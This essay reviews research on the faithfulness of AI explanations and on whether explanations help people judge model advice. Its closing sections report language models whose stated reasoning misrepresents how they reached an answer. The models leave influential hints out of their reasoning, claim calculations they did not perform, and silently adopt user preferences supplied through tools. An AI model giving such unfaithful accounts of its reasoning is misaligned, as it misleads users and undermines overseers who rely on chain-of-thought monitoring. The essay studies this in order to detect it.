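Researchers therefore plant a cause for the model to rely on. *Hide and Seek* (2026) added a coloured block, with a different colour for each class, to between 0 and 100% of the training images, and trained a separate classifier at each rate. As blocks became more common, the classifiers relied on them more and got worse at recognising images without them. A faithful explanation method should then assign less importance to the real content of the images. With the method the paper introduces, that importance fell along with the classifiers'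 accuracy, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets.

An explanation should highlight a planted cause only if the model uses it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates what determines the correct label from what influences the model's prediction, and measures faithfulness only against the second. If a classifier had ignored the blocks, an explanation that highlighted them would have been wrong. Passing such a test is also limited evidence, because a method that finds a bright square in a corner may miss a subtler cause.

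All these tests change the inputs or the training data. Activation patching applies the same idea to components inside the model.

### What random weights revealed

Researchers can also test a method by erasing what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting at the output. They drew saliency maps at each stage. By the end, none of the network's training remained, so any map that depended on it should have changed substantially.

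Plain gradients, which measure how much a slight change in each pixel would affect the output, gave different maps for the trained network and the random one, as did a method called GradCAM. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values as it works back from the output to the pixels, gave almost the same map for both, so its map would not help an engineer find a fault in the network.

The maps often looked convincing anyway. With Integrated Gradients, the shape of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The pixels' ranking stayed similar if the researchers ignored plus and minus signs, but the similarity vanished almost immediately if they included the signs. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that involves no trained model, produces pictures strikingly like some saliency maps. A viewer who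 sees the bird's outline in a map assumes that the network relied on the bird.

In a second test, they trained networks to memorise shuffled labels for the training images. These networks could only guess on new images, but Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer.

Other researchers soon found limits to these tests. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues reported in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) that conclusions about images did not carry over directly to text. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backprop highlighted that object and passed.

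Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, made the most damaging criticism. The test gives high scores to maps that change a lot, so a useless method that draws random noise scores very well. A faithful map should also stay partly the same when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to a smooth stretch of lake, the lake can't affect the output, whatever the upper layers do. Guided Backprop even did better than plain gradients when Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. They concluded that researchers should not use the test to rank methods.

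Researchers still use the test in 2026, but they expect less of it. *Playing the network backward* (2026) repeats it without one of the similarity measures that Binder and colleagues criticised, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a "complementary diagnostic tool". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the two tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative. Passing any single version of the test may not even be necessary, since Guided Backprop failed the original and passed a modified one. The original warning still stands, though, and Barez and colleagues repeat it.

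Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea beyond saliency maps in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, had a language model describe each feature, and scored the descriptions by how well they predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, descriptions of the random models' features scored about as well as those of trained models' features. The random models' features were simpler, though, and tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens. In trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

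So the descriptions may have been accurate, but they described something the model hadn't learned. To rule this out, Méloux and colleagues suggest running the same analysis on a randomised network, or on a stricter control, such as a partly trained copy or a copy with only one block randomised.

### Why human agreement is the wrong test

Researchers often ask people to mark the part of an image or text that justifies the correct answer, then score explanations by how closely they match. This measures only plausibility. Suppose experienced loan officers write down reasons for a thousand refusals and mostly mention debt. If the bank's network actually relies on postcodes, an explanation that reveals this will score lower than one that always cites debt. The problem is worst when the model makes a mistake, because the officers' reasons describe what the model should have done.

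Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested the effects of training a network to agree with people. They pasted pictures of clothes onto unrelated backgrounds and added shortcuts, such as a coloured square that usually matched the type of clothing. They trained networks in two ways. One rewarded the network when its saliency map fell on the clothes. The other changed the training images, for example by removing everything except the clothes.

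Rewarding good-looking maps during training increased the share of importance that fell on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the researchers broke the link between shortcut and clothing, those networks were at most 1.6 points more accurate than ordinary ones. Anyone who judged them by their maps alone would have overestimated how much the training had changed them. Changing the training images instead improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Neither method reliably made the explanations more faithful in tests that altered the input.

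Asking users which explanation they prefer has the same weakness. An applicant choosing between "your debts were too high" and "your postcode, your debts and eleven smaller factors" may well prefer the short, familiar reason, even if the long one is true. A satisfaction scale would record that preference but not the error.

Checking whether users make better decisions doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would accept the answers with sensible-looking highlights, reject the others, and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

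Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that people tend to overtrust explanations that follow best practice in explainable AI, and they demonstrated the problem in a user study. Plausibility still matters, because a faithful explanation that nobody believes won't help the applicant. The bank should therefore check faithfulness first and then ask people about the versions that pass.

### Degrees and levels of faithfulness

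Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any method to be perfectly faithful. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so a critic who tries hard enough can nearly always find an input for which it is wrong. They call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and ask researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks or groups of similar inputs.

The loan formula shows why this is reasonable. "We refuse anyone who owes more than $25,000" is right for applicants with an average income and five years in the job, since their score is 45 minus their debt in thousands. It is wrong about the neighbour, who owes $27,000 and got the loan. Calling the rule faithful or unfaithful would hide which applicants it works for. But Jacovi and Goldberg left open how to measure degrees of faithfulness, and the conflicting results of deletion tests suggest that a single number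 won't be enough.

Faithfulness also depends on whether an explanation is meant to describe a program's outputs or how it computes them. Suppose one bank's program adds up points, while another bank's program looks up the same scores in an enormous table. Deletion tests can't distinguish the two programs because they give the same answer for every applicant. The explanation "A thousand dollars more debt would have lowered your score by a point" is true of both programs, but "The program subtracted a point for each thousand dollars you owe" is true only of the one that adds.

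Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption that two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. The two programs are a counterexample, unless "reasoning" means only the relation between inputs and outputs. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) similarly argues that deletion and insertion scores for image networks show only whether the highlighted pixels control the output, so researchers have to examine the hidden computation separately.

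The most detailed explanation is not necessarily the only faithful one. Kovalerchuk and colleagues argue that a complete causal account may exceed human abilities. People may be able to follow any small part of a decision tree with hundreds of nodes, but nobody can take in the whole tree, so they need coarser descriptions, such as "large" instead of an exact threshold. More generally, Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as a simpler model that stands in for the original, and judge it by how well it answers a chosen set of questions.

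On this view, researchers have to state which questions an explanation is meant to answer before they can say whether it is faithful. An applicant who wants to know what would have changed the decision needs only the relation between inputs and outputs, while an auditor who wants to know how the network will treat applicants in a new city may need to look inside it. A company could choose questions that its explanation answers well, so a claim of faithfulness should state the questions.

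### When simplification becomes falsehood

Rudin objected that any simplified explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, answers that scientists routinely explain things with false statements. The ideal gas law treats the particles of a gas as if they never interacted. The particles do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions hardly affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Physicists can check this by adding corrections for the interactions and seeing that the corrections contribute almost nothing.

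Sullivan contrasts this with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, its designers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms spread much further. As a result, the model attributed too much of the pollution to farms and too little to roads, and the designers later removed the assumption.

Sullivan applies a standard from the philosopher Michael Strevens, that a simplification may distort only what makes no difference to the thing it explains. Sullivan reports that Fleisher has defended attribution methods on these grounds, because they are simple and pick out the inputs that made a difference. But Sullivan finds that leading attribution and counterfactual methods often fail the standard. Critics have also shown that people can manipulate these methods. For example, Slack and colleagues hid the most important input from both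 LIME and SHAP.

It can be hard to tell which factors made no difference to a decision. Suppose the loan officer tells our applicant, "It was your debts." An average income and average time in the job would together have raised the score to 20, and the bank would have approved the loan with the same debts. Leaving these factors out seems justified only when each is considered separately, because neither change would have been enough alone.

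The short answer is faithful if the applicant only wants to know which single average figure would have reversed the refusal. But it could lead an applicant who wants to know how to get a loan next time to believe that paying off debt is their only option. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) counts incomplete information among the ways explanations can unintentionally deceive people. The officer could avoid this by adding that a raise of $10,000 and two more years in the same job would also be enough.

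## Whether explanations help people judge a model's advice

A loan officer who receives a faithful explanation still has to decide whether to accept the model's recommendation. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, distinguish underreliance (rejecting correct advice) from overreliance (accepting incorrect advice). They measure overreliance as the percentage of the AI's wrong answers that people accept.

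Suppose an officer reviews 100 applications with help from a model that recommends approving or refusing each one, and the model is right about 80 of them. Because there are only two options, she decides correctly whenever she follows correct advice or rejects wrong advice.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice she follows, out of 80 | 60 | 68 |
| Wrong advice she follows, out of 20 | 10 | 18 |
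| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 60 + 10 = 70 | 68 + 2 = 70 |
| Overreliance | 50% | 90% |

With explanations, she follows the model 16 more times, and the model is wrong in half of those cases. Researchers who measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations made no difference, while those who measured only how often she agreed with the model might conclude that the explanations had built trust. With or without explanations, she would have done better by always following the model, which would have given her 80 correct decisions.

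The effect on accuracy depends on how good the model is:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − o)

Here p is the share of cases the model gets right, a is the share of right advice the officer follows, and o is her overreliance. The explanations raised a from 0.75 to 0.85 and o from 0.5 to 0.9. The same change would raise her accuracy from 72.5% to 77.5% if the model is right 90% of the time, but lower it from 65% to 55% if the model is right 60% of the time. Better accuracy therefore doesn't show that explanations help people tell good advice from bad. Vasconcelos and colleagues raise this doubt about earlier studies in which the AI was much more accurate than the participants, who would have improved by trusting it blindly.

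### A readable formula for apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. They ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a model, which in its simpler version was:

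price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups of about 250. Two groups used this formula, one with its numbers visible and the other with the formula as a black box. Two more used a version with eight inputs, which was also visible to one group and hidden from the other. The last group had no model. The four groups with a model saw the same prediction for every apartment but one, so the differences between them should mostly reflect how the researchers presented the model.

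After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve new ones, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. On the ten ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's predictions best (p < 0.001), so they had a good mental model of it by one of the measures in DARPA's original plan. But they did not follow its predictions significantly more closely than people who used the eight-input black box (p = 0.5), although the model was more accurate than the participants.

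The researchers chose the last two apartments to expose a weakness in the model, which adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few people live there. One, an invented apartment, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000, of which $700,000 comes from the two extra bathrooms. Anyone who could see the formula could have worked this out, yet people who saw a model's numbers stayed closer to the inflated price than people who used a black box (p = 0.003). The harm was small, since the variances in the paper imply a gap of about $37,000, a little over 2% of the model's price.

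The evidence from the other apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, is mixed. People who saw the numbers made worse estimates of its sale price, but they did not stay significantly closer to the model's prediction. People with no model made better estimates than people who had one.

A second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided the prices by ten to bring them closer to typical American prices. Again, people who saw the numbers corrected the three-bathroom apartment's price less, and this time the gap was between 4 and 5% of the model's price.

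The third experiment had 1,000 participants, who estimated the price of every apartment before they knew there would be a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This let the researchers calculate a measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate toward the model's prediction. Someone who first says $900,000, sees a prediction of $1,300,000 and settles on $1,100,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5, because they moved half the way. This separates people who change their minds from people who agreed with the model all along. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the simple visible formula and the eight-input black box. Seeing the numbers no longer made people significantly worse at correcting the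 unusual apartments.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes for the earlier harm. One was information overload, since a screen full of numbers might keep people from noticing an apartment's odd layout. The other was anchoring. In the first two experiments, people who understood the formula guessed correctly that the model would predict a high price, and they could still see that guess when they made their own estimate.

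In the fourth experiment, 800 people used the two-input model without first guessing its predictions. Half of them saw a red warning about unusual combinations of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, people who saw no warning corrected the model less on both unusual apartments if they could see the formula (p < 0.001). Among people who saw the warning, the formula made no significant difference. Anchoring on their own guesses can't be the whole explanation for the harm, because these people made no guesses. Information overload fits the results better, but the warning also told people to take the layout into account, which might have helped them whatever the cause of their mistake.

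The explanation in these experiments was completely faithful because it was the model itself. People understood the simpler version well enough to predict its output, but they didn't get better at noticing its mistakes. They may have felt more confident. In the first experiment, they rated the simple visible formula's predictions as more likely to be right than the eight-input black box's, but the difference was small and did not recur in the second experiment.

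Transparency did help the researchers, who could see that the formula would overvalue bathrooms and so invented apartments it would misprice. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. A readable model may therefore help an auditor look for its weaknesses, even if it doesn't help an officer judge one case after another.

The experiments covered one model, one kind of decision and people with no special training. Participants also earned the same amount however accurate they were, so they had little reason to work hard on an unusual apartment.

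### Persuasive explanations

A formula might overwhelm people, but language models can turn an explanation into fluent prose. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps. The 320 participants judged either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. A quarter of the participants saw only this, and the rest also read the model's explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

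Each participant made 20 decisions and found out after each one whether it was correct. Accuracy did not change significantly as the explanations became more persuasive (p = 0.44), although the researchers had expected it to fall. Only neutral explanations significantly increased how often people followed the AI, compared with showing the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The effect was weaker for somewhat persuasive explanations, and extremely persuasive ones may have put some people off.

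When the researchers looked at right and wrong predictions separately, they found that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, as in the loan officer's table. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs to be confirmed in a new experiment. The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, even though timing began only after the whole text had appeared.

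About 30% of participants who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the AI, compared with 31% of those who read neutral explanations, 22.5% of those who read somewhat persuasive ones, and 23.8% of those who read extremely persuasive ones. The differences were not statistically significant, and they provide no evidence that more persuasive explanations help people improve on the AI.

iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports similar results from a more realistic task, in which evaluators screened real entries to a social impact challenge run by MIT Solve. Recommendations without explanations improved their decisions. Adding a written explanation made the evaluators more likely to follow the recommendations and less likely to challenge wrong ones, but did not improve their decisions. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) likewise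 describes such explanations as "trust heuristics rather than decision aids".

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

The same kind of explanation can have different effects on different tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of support on visual puzzles, where people work out which picture completes a grid of shapes, and on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The first version, which appeared in April as *The Persuasion Paradox*, claimed that explanations suppressed people's ability to recover from the AI's errors on the puzzles, but the revised version from August no longer makes that claim.

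The main puzzle study had 100 participants and the LSAT study had 80, all university students in science and engineering. For each study, the researchers chose ten hard questions, six that the AI answered correctly and four that it answered incorrectly. They paid participants for every correct answer.

People solved the puzzles much more accurately when they saw the AI's answer than when they worked alone. Adding written explanations, heatmaps of the parts of the picture that affected the answer, or the probabilities the AI gave to each option produced no significant further gain. People who read written explanations corrected the fewest of the AI's wrong answers and people who saw probabilities corrected the most, but these differences were not statistically significant either. The data are therefore compatible with some harm from explanations, but they don't establish it.

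A smaller puzzle study, with 27 students, separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of the explanation. Participants gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could revise their answer after each step. The analysis covered cases in which their first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was wrong, 33.67% of their answers were correct before they saw the explanation, and the same percentage were correct afterwards. When the AI was right, the percentage correct fell from 65% to 62%. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, but it suggests that people had largely made up their minds before they saw the explanation.

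On the LSAT questions, explanations written by a language model led to the highest accuracy and the best recovery from the AI's errors, ahead of both probabilities and explanations by human experts. One possible reason is that readers can compare an LSAT question directly with its explanation, since both are in words, but have to translate a written explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. The probabilities were also less informative on the LSAT, because the AI often gave wrong answers a probability close to 100%. Cohen and colleagues can't tell which reason mattered, since the two studies differed in several ways.

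When researchers pool many experiments, the average benefit of explanations is small. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis with 4,589 participants, found that people performed better with AI advice and explanations than with no help, but most of the benefit came from the advice. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even the small average may be too high. The type of explanation had no significant effect. Marusich and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which also found that explanations added little benefit over predictions alone.

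### Mazes and the cost of checking

An average close to zero may combine experiments in which explanations helped with others in which they didn't. Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed a way to tell the two kinds apart. In their view, people decide, perhaps without noticing, whether checking the AI is worth the effort. An explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

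Suppose a loan officer would spend up to 30 minutes to avoid one wrong decision, and the AI is wrong in one case out of five. If checking always catches the AI's mistakes, it is worth an average of 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes per case to her.

| Application | Minutes to check without an explanation | Minutes to check with one | What the explanation changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3 | 3 | Nothing, because she checks anyway |
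| Complicated, with an explanation that is hard to check | 20 | 15 | Nothing, because she accepts the advice anyway |
| Complicated, with an explanation that is easy to check | 20 | 2 | She now checks the advice |

If a mistake mattered four times as much to her, checking would be worth 24 minutes, and she would check all three even without an explanation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 731 online participants to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its suggested path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

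In the first of five experiments, highlighting the path made no clear difference to overreliance in small or medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. The researchers had expected a reduction in medium mazes too.

The next experiment replaced the highlighted path with written directions, such as "left, up, right". These contained the same information but took more effort to follow, and people who received them accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted path. They did no better than people who saw no explanation.

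The researchers then made the errors as obvious as possible by showing the path in blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong answer. The group was small, but the result is evidence against the idea that people accept an AI's advice whatever they see.

People also relied less on the model's wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. In the last experiment, people valued explanations more when they were easier to understand and when the mazes were harder, as the researchers had predicted.

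### What people can check

Mazes are unusual because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right, and people can check the path by looking at it. They don't need to know how the AI found it. The AI in this experiment was simulated, and the researchers generated the paths themselves, so the explanations helped people judge the advice without describing how any real model works.

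Explanations of loan decisions usually don't let a loan officer verify the recommendation. "Debt: −15" can describe exactly what the formula did, but it doesn't prove that the applicant would fail to repay. The officer can confirm that the debt figure is correct and still not know whether the recommendation is good.

Such an explanation can help the officer if it reminds her of relevant information the model doesn't use. Suppose an applicant earns $40,000, owes $30,000 and has spent twelve years in the same job. The score is 10 + 20 − 30 + 24 = 24, so the bank's formula recommends approval. If the officer knows that the applicant's employer is about to close, seeing that 24 points came from those twelve years could show her why the recommendation is unsafe. But the apartment experiments suggest that she might not make the connection. Participants could see that three bathrooms were odd for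 a one-bedroom apartment, but many needed a warning to act on it.

These results suggest that explanations help people judge a model's advice when they make a wrong answer easy to recognise. People must be able to compare the explanation with something they can see or already know, and must have enough reason to do so. Otherwise, an explanation may just give them another reason to agree.

An LSAT question includes the text its answer depends on, so a reader can check an argument against that text. Participants in Marusich and colleagues' experiment had little to check a persuasive paragraph against, because the short table of facts they saw could not establish that a particular student would pass a class.

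Explanations also helped people in two medical sources. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a study of how people without medical training understand radiology reports, describes cases in which the AI and the unaided person were both wrong, but the person switched to the right answer after seeing the explanation for the AI's wrong one. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, cites an experiment in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The review links appropriate trust to several factors, including relevant explanations that match clinical reasoning. Clinicians can presumably check such explanations against what they know.

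The effort needed to check an explanation doesn't fully account for whether it helps. On the LSAT, readers could also check the experts' explanations against the question, yet those worked less well than the language model's. The reasoning can also become circular if researchers judge an explanation easy to check only after finding that it helped. A better test would first measure how long people take to find errors when given each explanation, then use those times to predict overreliance in a separate experiment on several kinds of task.

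### Making people think first

Designers can also try to make people do more of the checking themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies for overreliance into those that help people understand the system and those that encourage them to consider the evidence for themselves. The second kind includes cognitive forcing, which makes it harder to accept advice without thinking, for example by making people wait before they see an explanation. It also includes Miller's evaluative AI, which gives people evidence for and against the options instead of recommending one.

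Vasconcelos and colleagues report that in a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cognitive forcing reduced reliance on the AI's right predictions as well as its wrong ones. This can cancel out the benefit. If a forced delay cut the wrong advice the loan officer follows from 18 cases to 10, but also cut the right advice she follows from 68 to 60, she would still make 70 correct decisions.

In one of the apartment experiments, seeing the formula did no significant harm when people had already estimated every price, which gives some support for asking people for their own answer first. But that experiment also changed the training and showed the unusual apartments twice, so the early estimates may not explain the result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest combining early estimates with automatic warnings about unusual cases, and hiding a model's details until the user asks for them.

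Giving an early answer can also make people reluctant to change it. In the smaller puzzle study, people whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36% of the time when they were most confident. Sticking with a confident answer helps only if that answer is right.

Simpler measures may be enough in some settings. Marusich and colleagues cite tests by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to help people rely on language models appropriately. Other measures reduced overreliance but slowed decisions. In Marusich's earlier work, people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain a prediction was, though this can't reveal an error in a prediction marked as certain.

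Explanations might also teach people to make better decisions, even if they don't improve the current ones. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues argue in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that explanations can do this if they address the mistake a person is likely to make. A loan officer who tends to overlook debt could learn why the model's recommendation differs from her own likely decision.

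This kind of learning usually requires feedback on whether people were right, and few experiments provide it. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) examined 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only 10 included such feedback. None compared people who received it with people who did not. Loan officers may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and they never find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

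People may also resist the designs that work best. In Buçinca and colleagues' 2021 experiment, participants performed best with the interfaces they liked and trusted least. A bank that let its officers choose their favourite interface might therefore get worse decisions.

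## Language models that explain themselves

A bank could replace its scoring formula with a language model that reads the application, refuses the loan, explains the refusal in a letter and answers the applicant's questions, adjusting the explanation to that person. This is the hardest case for treating interpreting a model and explaining it to people as separate problems, because if the model could report its own reasons, the bank might not need anyone to trace circuits or design a display.

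### Two accounts of one sum

In a 2025 study, Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. The attribution graph, which maps how features affect one another, contained two parallel routes to the sum. In the route for approximate size, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. In the route for last digits, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, these results point to 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

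The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. People learn this method at school, but the graph showed no sign of it. The graph for this conversation contained the same addition features as the graph for the sum alone, so the wording of the question doesn't account for the mismatch.

An intervention on a citation task supports the last-digit route. The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The correct year was 1995, which the model could work out by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

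Anthropic's explanation is that Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately developed an internal way of adding that no text described. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe another unfamiliar method in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that the models add by a method resembling a clock. For example, on a dial marked 0 to 9, moving nine marks on from 6 lands on 5, the last digit of 6 + 9.

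The schoolbook account still describes a correct way to add, so a child could learn from it and anyone could use it to check the answer. But it would be a poor guide for an engineer debugging the model. Suppose the model had answered 85. An engineer who believed the schoolbook account would look for a failure to carry the 1. One who used the traced account would check whether the rough route's estimate was too low, because an estimate of 88, for example, would lead to 85, the closest number ending in 5.

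### Reasoning written before the answer

Haiku explained the sum after answering, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. A chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, can help cause the answer because each token becomes part of the input for the next one.

The steps a language model writes out don't always match how it reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a problem requiring the square root of 0.64, where the features inside the model did match the steps in its text. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

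Tracing of this kind took a few hours of human effort even for prompts of a few dozen words, and a chain of thought can be thousands of words long. Most researchers therefore test the text without examining the model's internals. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) describe three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful and a test for each.

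| What goes wrong | What researchers do | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| The text justifies an answer the model had already settled on | Add a hint to the question | The answer follows the hint, but the text doesn't mention it |
| Writing gives the model room to compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Shorten or alter the text | The answers don't get worse as expected |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | Reword the text but keep its meaning | The answers get worse |

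No single test detects all three problems. The hint test is the most common, and the figures people quote as a model's "faithfulness" usually come from it.

### The hint test

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used multiple-choice exam questions. One asked which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. Without a hint, the model correctly chose the Mississippian culture. When the researchers added that a Stanford professor thought the answer was Hohokam, the model switched to that answer. A second language model judged whether the first had attributed the switch to the professor in its reasoning text, and merely repeating the professor's opinion did not count.

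The rate includes only switched answers. Suppose a bank's language model assesses 100 applications, then reassesses them with a note saying the branch manager would refuse them. If 20 approvals become refusals and the model's explanation attributes the refusal to the note in 12 of those cases, the rate is 12 ÷ 20 = 60%. The other 80 decisions don't count because there is no sign that the note affected them.

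Chua and Evans found that answers also changed for no obvious reason in about 1 to 5% of cases, while their hints usually changed 10 to 30% of the reasoning models' answers. A few switches therefore had nothing to do with the hint, and in those cases leaving the hint out of the text concealed nothing.

They tested three reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering, and compared them with ordinary language models.

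| Hint | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | QwQ-32B-Preview | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 59% | 68% | 47% | 13% |
| A black square beside one option, as in earlier examples | 25% | 35% | 17% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 34% | 47% | 16% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had given it | 6% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning counterpart of DeepSeek-R1, cited the professor as an influence on its answer only 7% of the time. When the user asked "Are you sure?", every model's rate was close to zero.

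Chua and Evans suspected that training caused the difference. Developers often reward ordinary models for text that people would like, and a confident argument for Hohokam reads better than one that wavers and then defers to a professor. DeepSeek-R1's main training instead rewarded correct answers, regardless of the reasoning. When Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score pairs of responses in place of a real reward system, it preferred the ones that didn't mention the hint. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that rewarding plausible text can make it less faithful.

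### Results from 2026

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the hint test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters a model used explained almost none of the variation.

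The kind of hint mattered more. The text mentioned 79.4% of influential hints that attributed the answer to an illicitly obtained answer key, but only 53.9% of those that attributed it to a professor and 35.5% of those that attributed it to the model's own earlier response. A bank that tested its model only with the answer-key hint would overestimate how often the text mentions social pressure.

These rates also depend heavily on the judge. When Young scored the same cases with a different procedure, the average rose to 82.6%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. That procedure searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to three language models. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 59% in Chua and Evans's professor test and 74.8% in Young's, but we can't conclude that the model became more faithful, because the hints and the judges were different.

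Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer shown to users. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as a sign that models systematically suppress the information. A more ordinary explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, a company that shows people only the final answer is making an interface decision to withhold the more informative text.

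Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, but a model working as an agent also reads emails, files and search results. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model could learn about the user's politics from their message or from a tool that retrieved, for example, their browsing history. The information was either a plain summary of the user's politics or raw material the model had to infer them from.

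They measured how often an answer followed the preference without the reasoning text recording a decision to do so:

silent adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose text records the decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and the text records the decision in 40% of those, silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. For every model, silent adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the information came through a tool. Raw material also usually produced more silent adoption than a plain summary.

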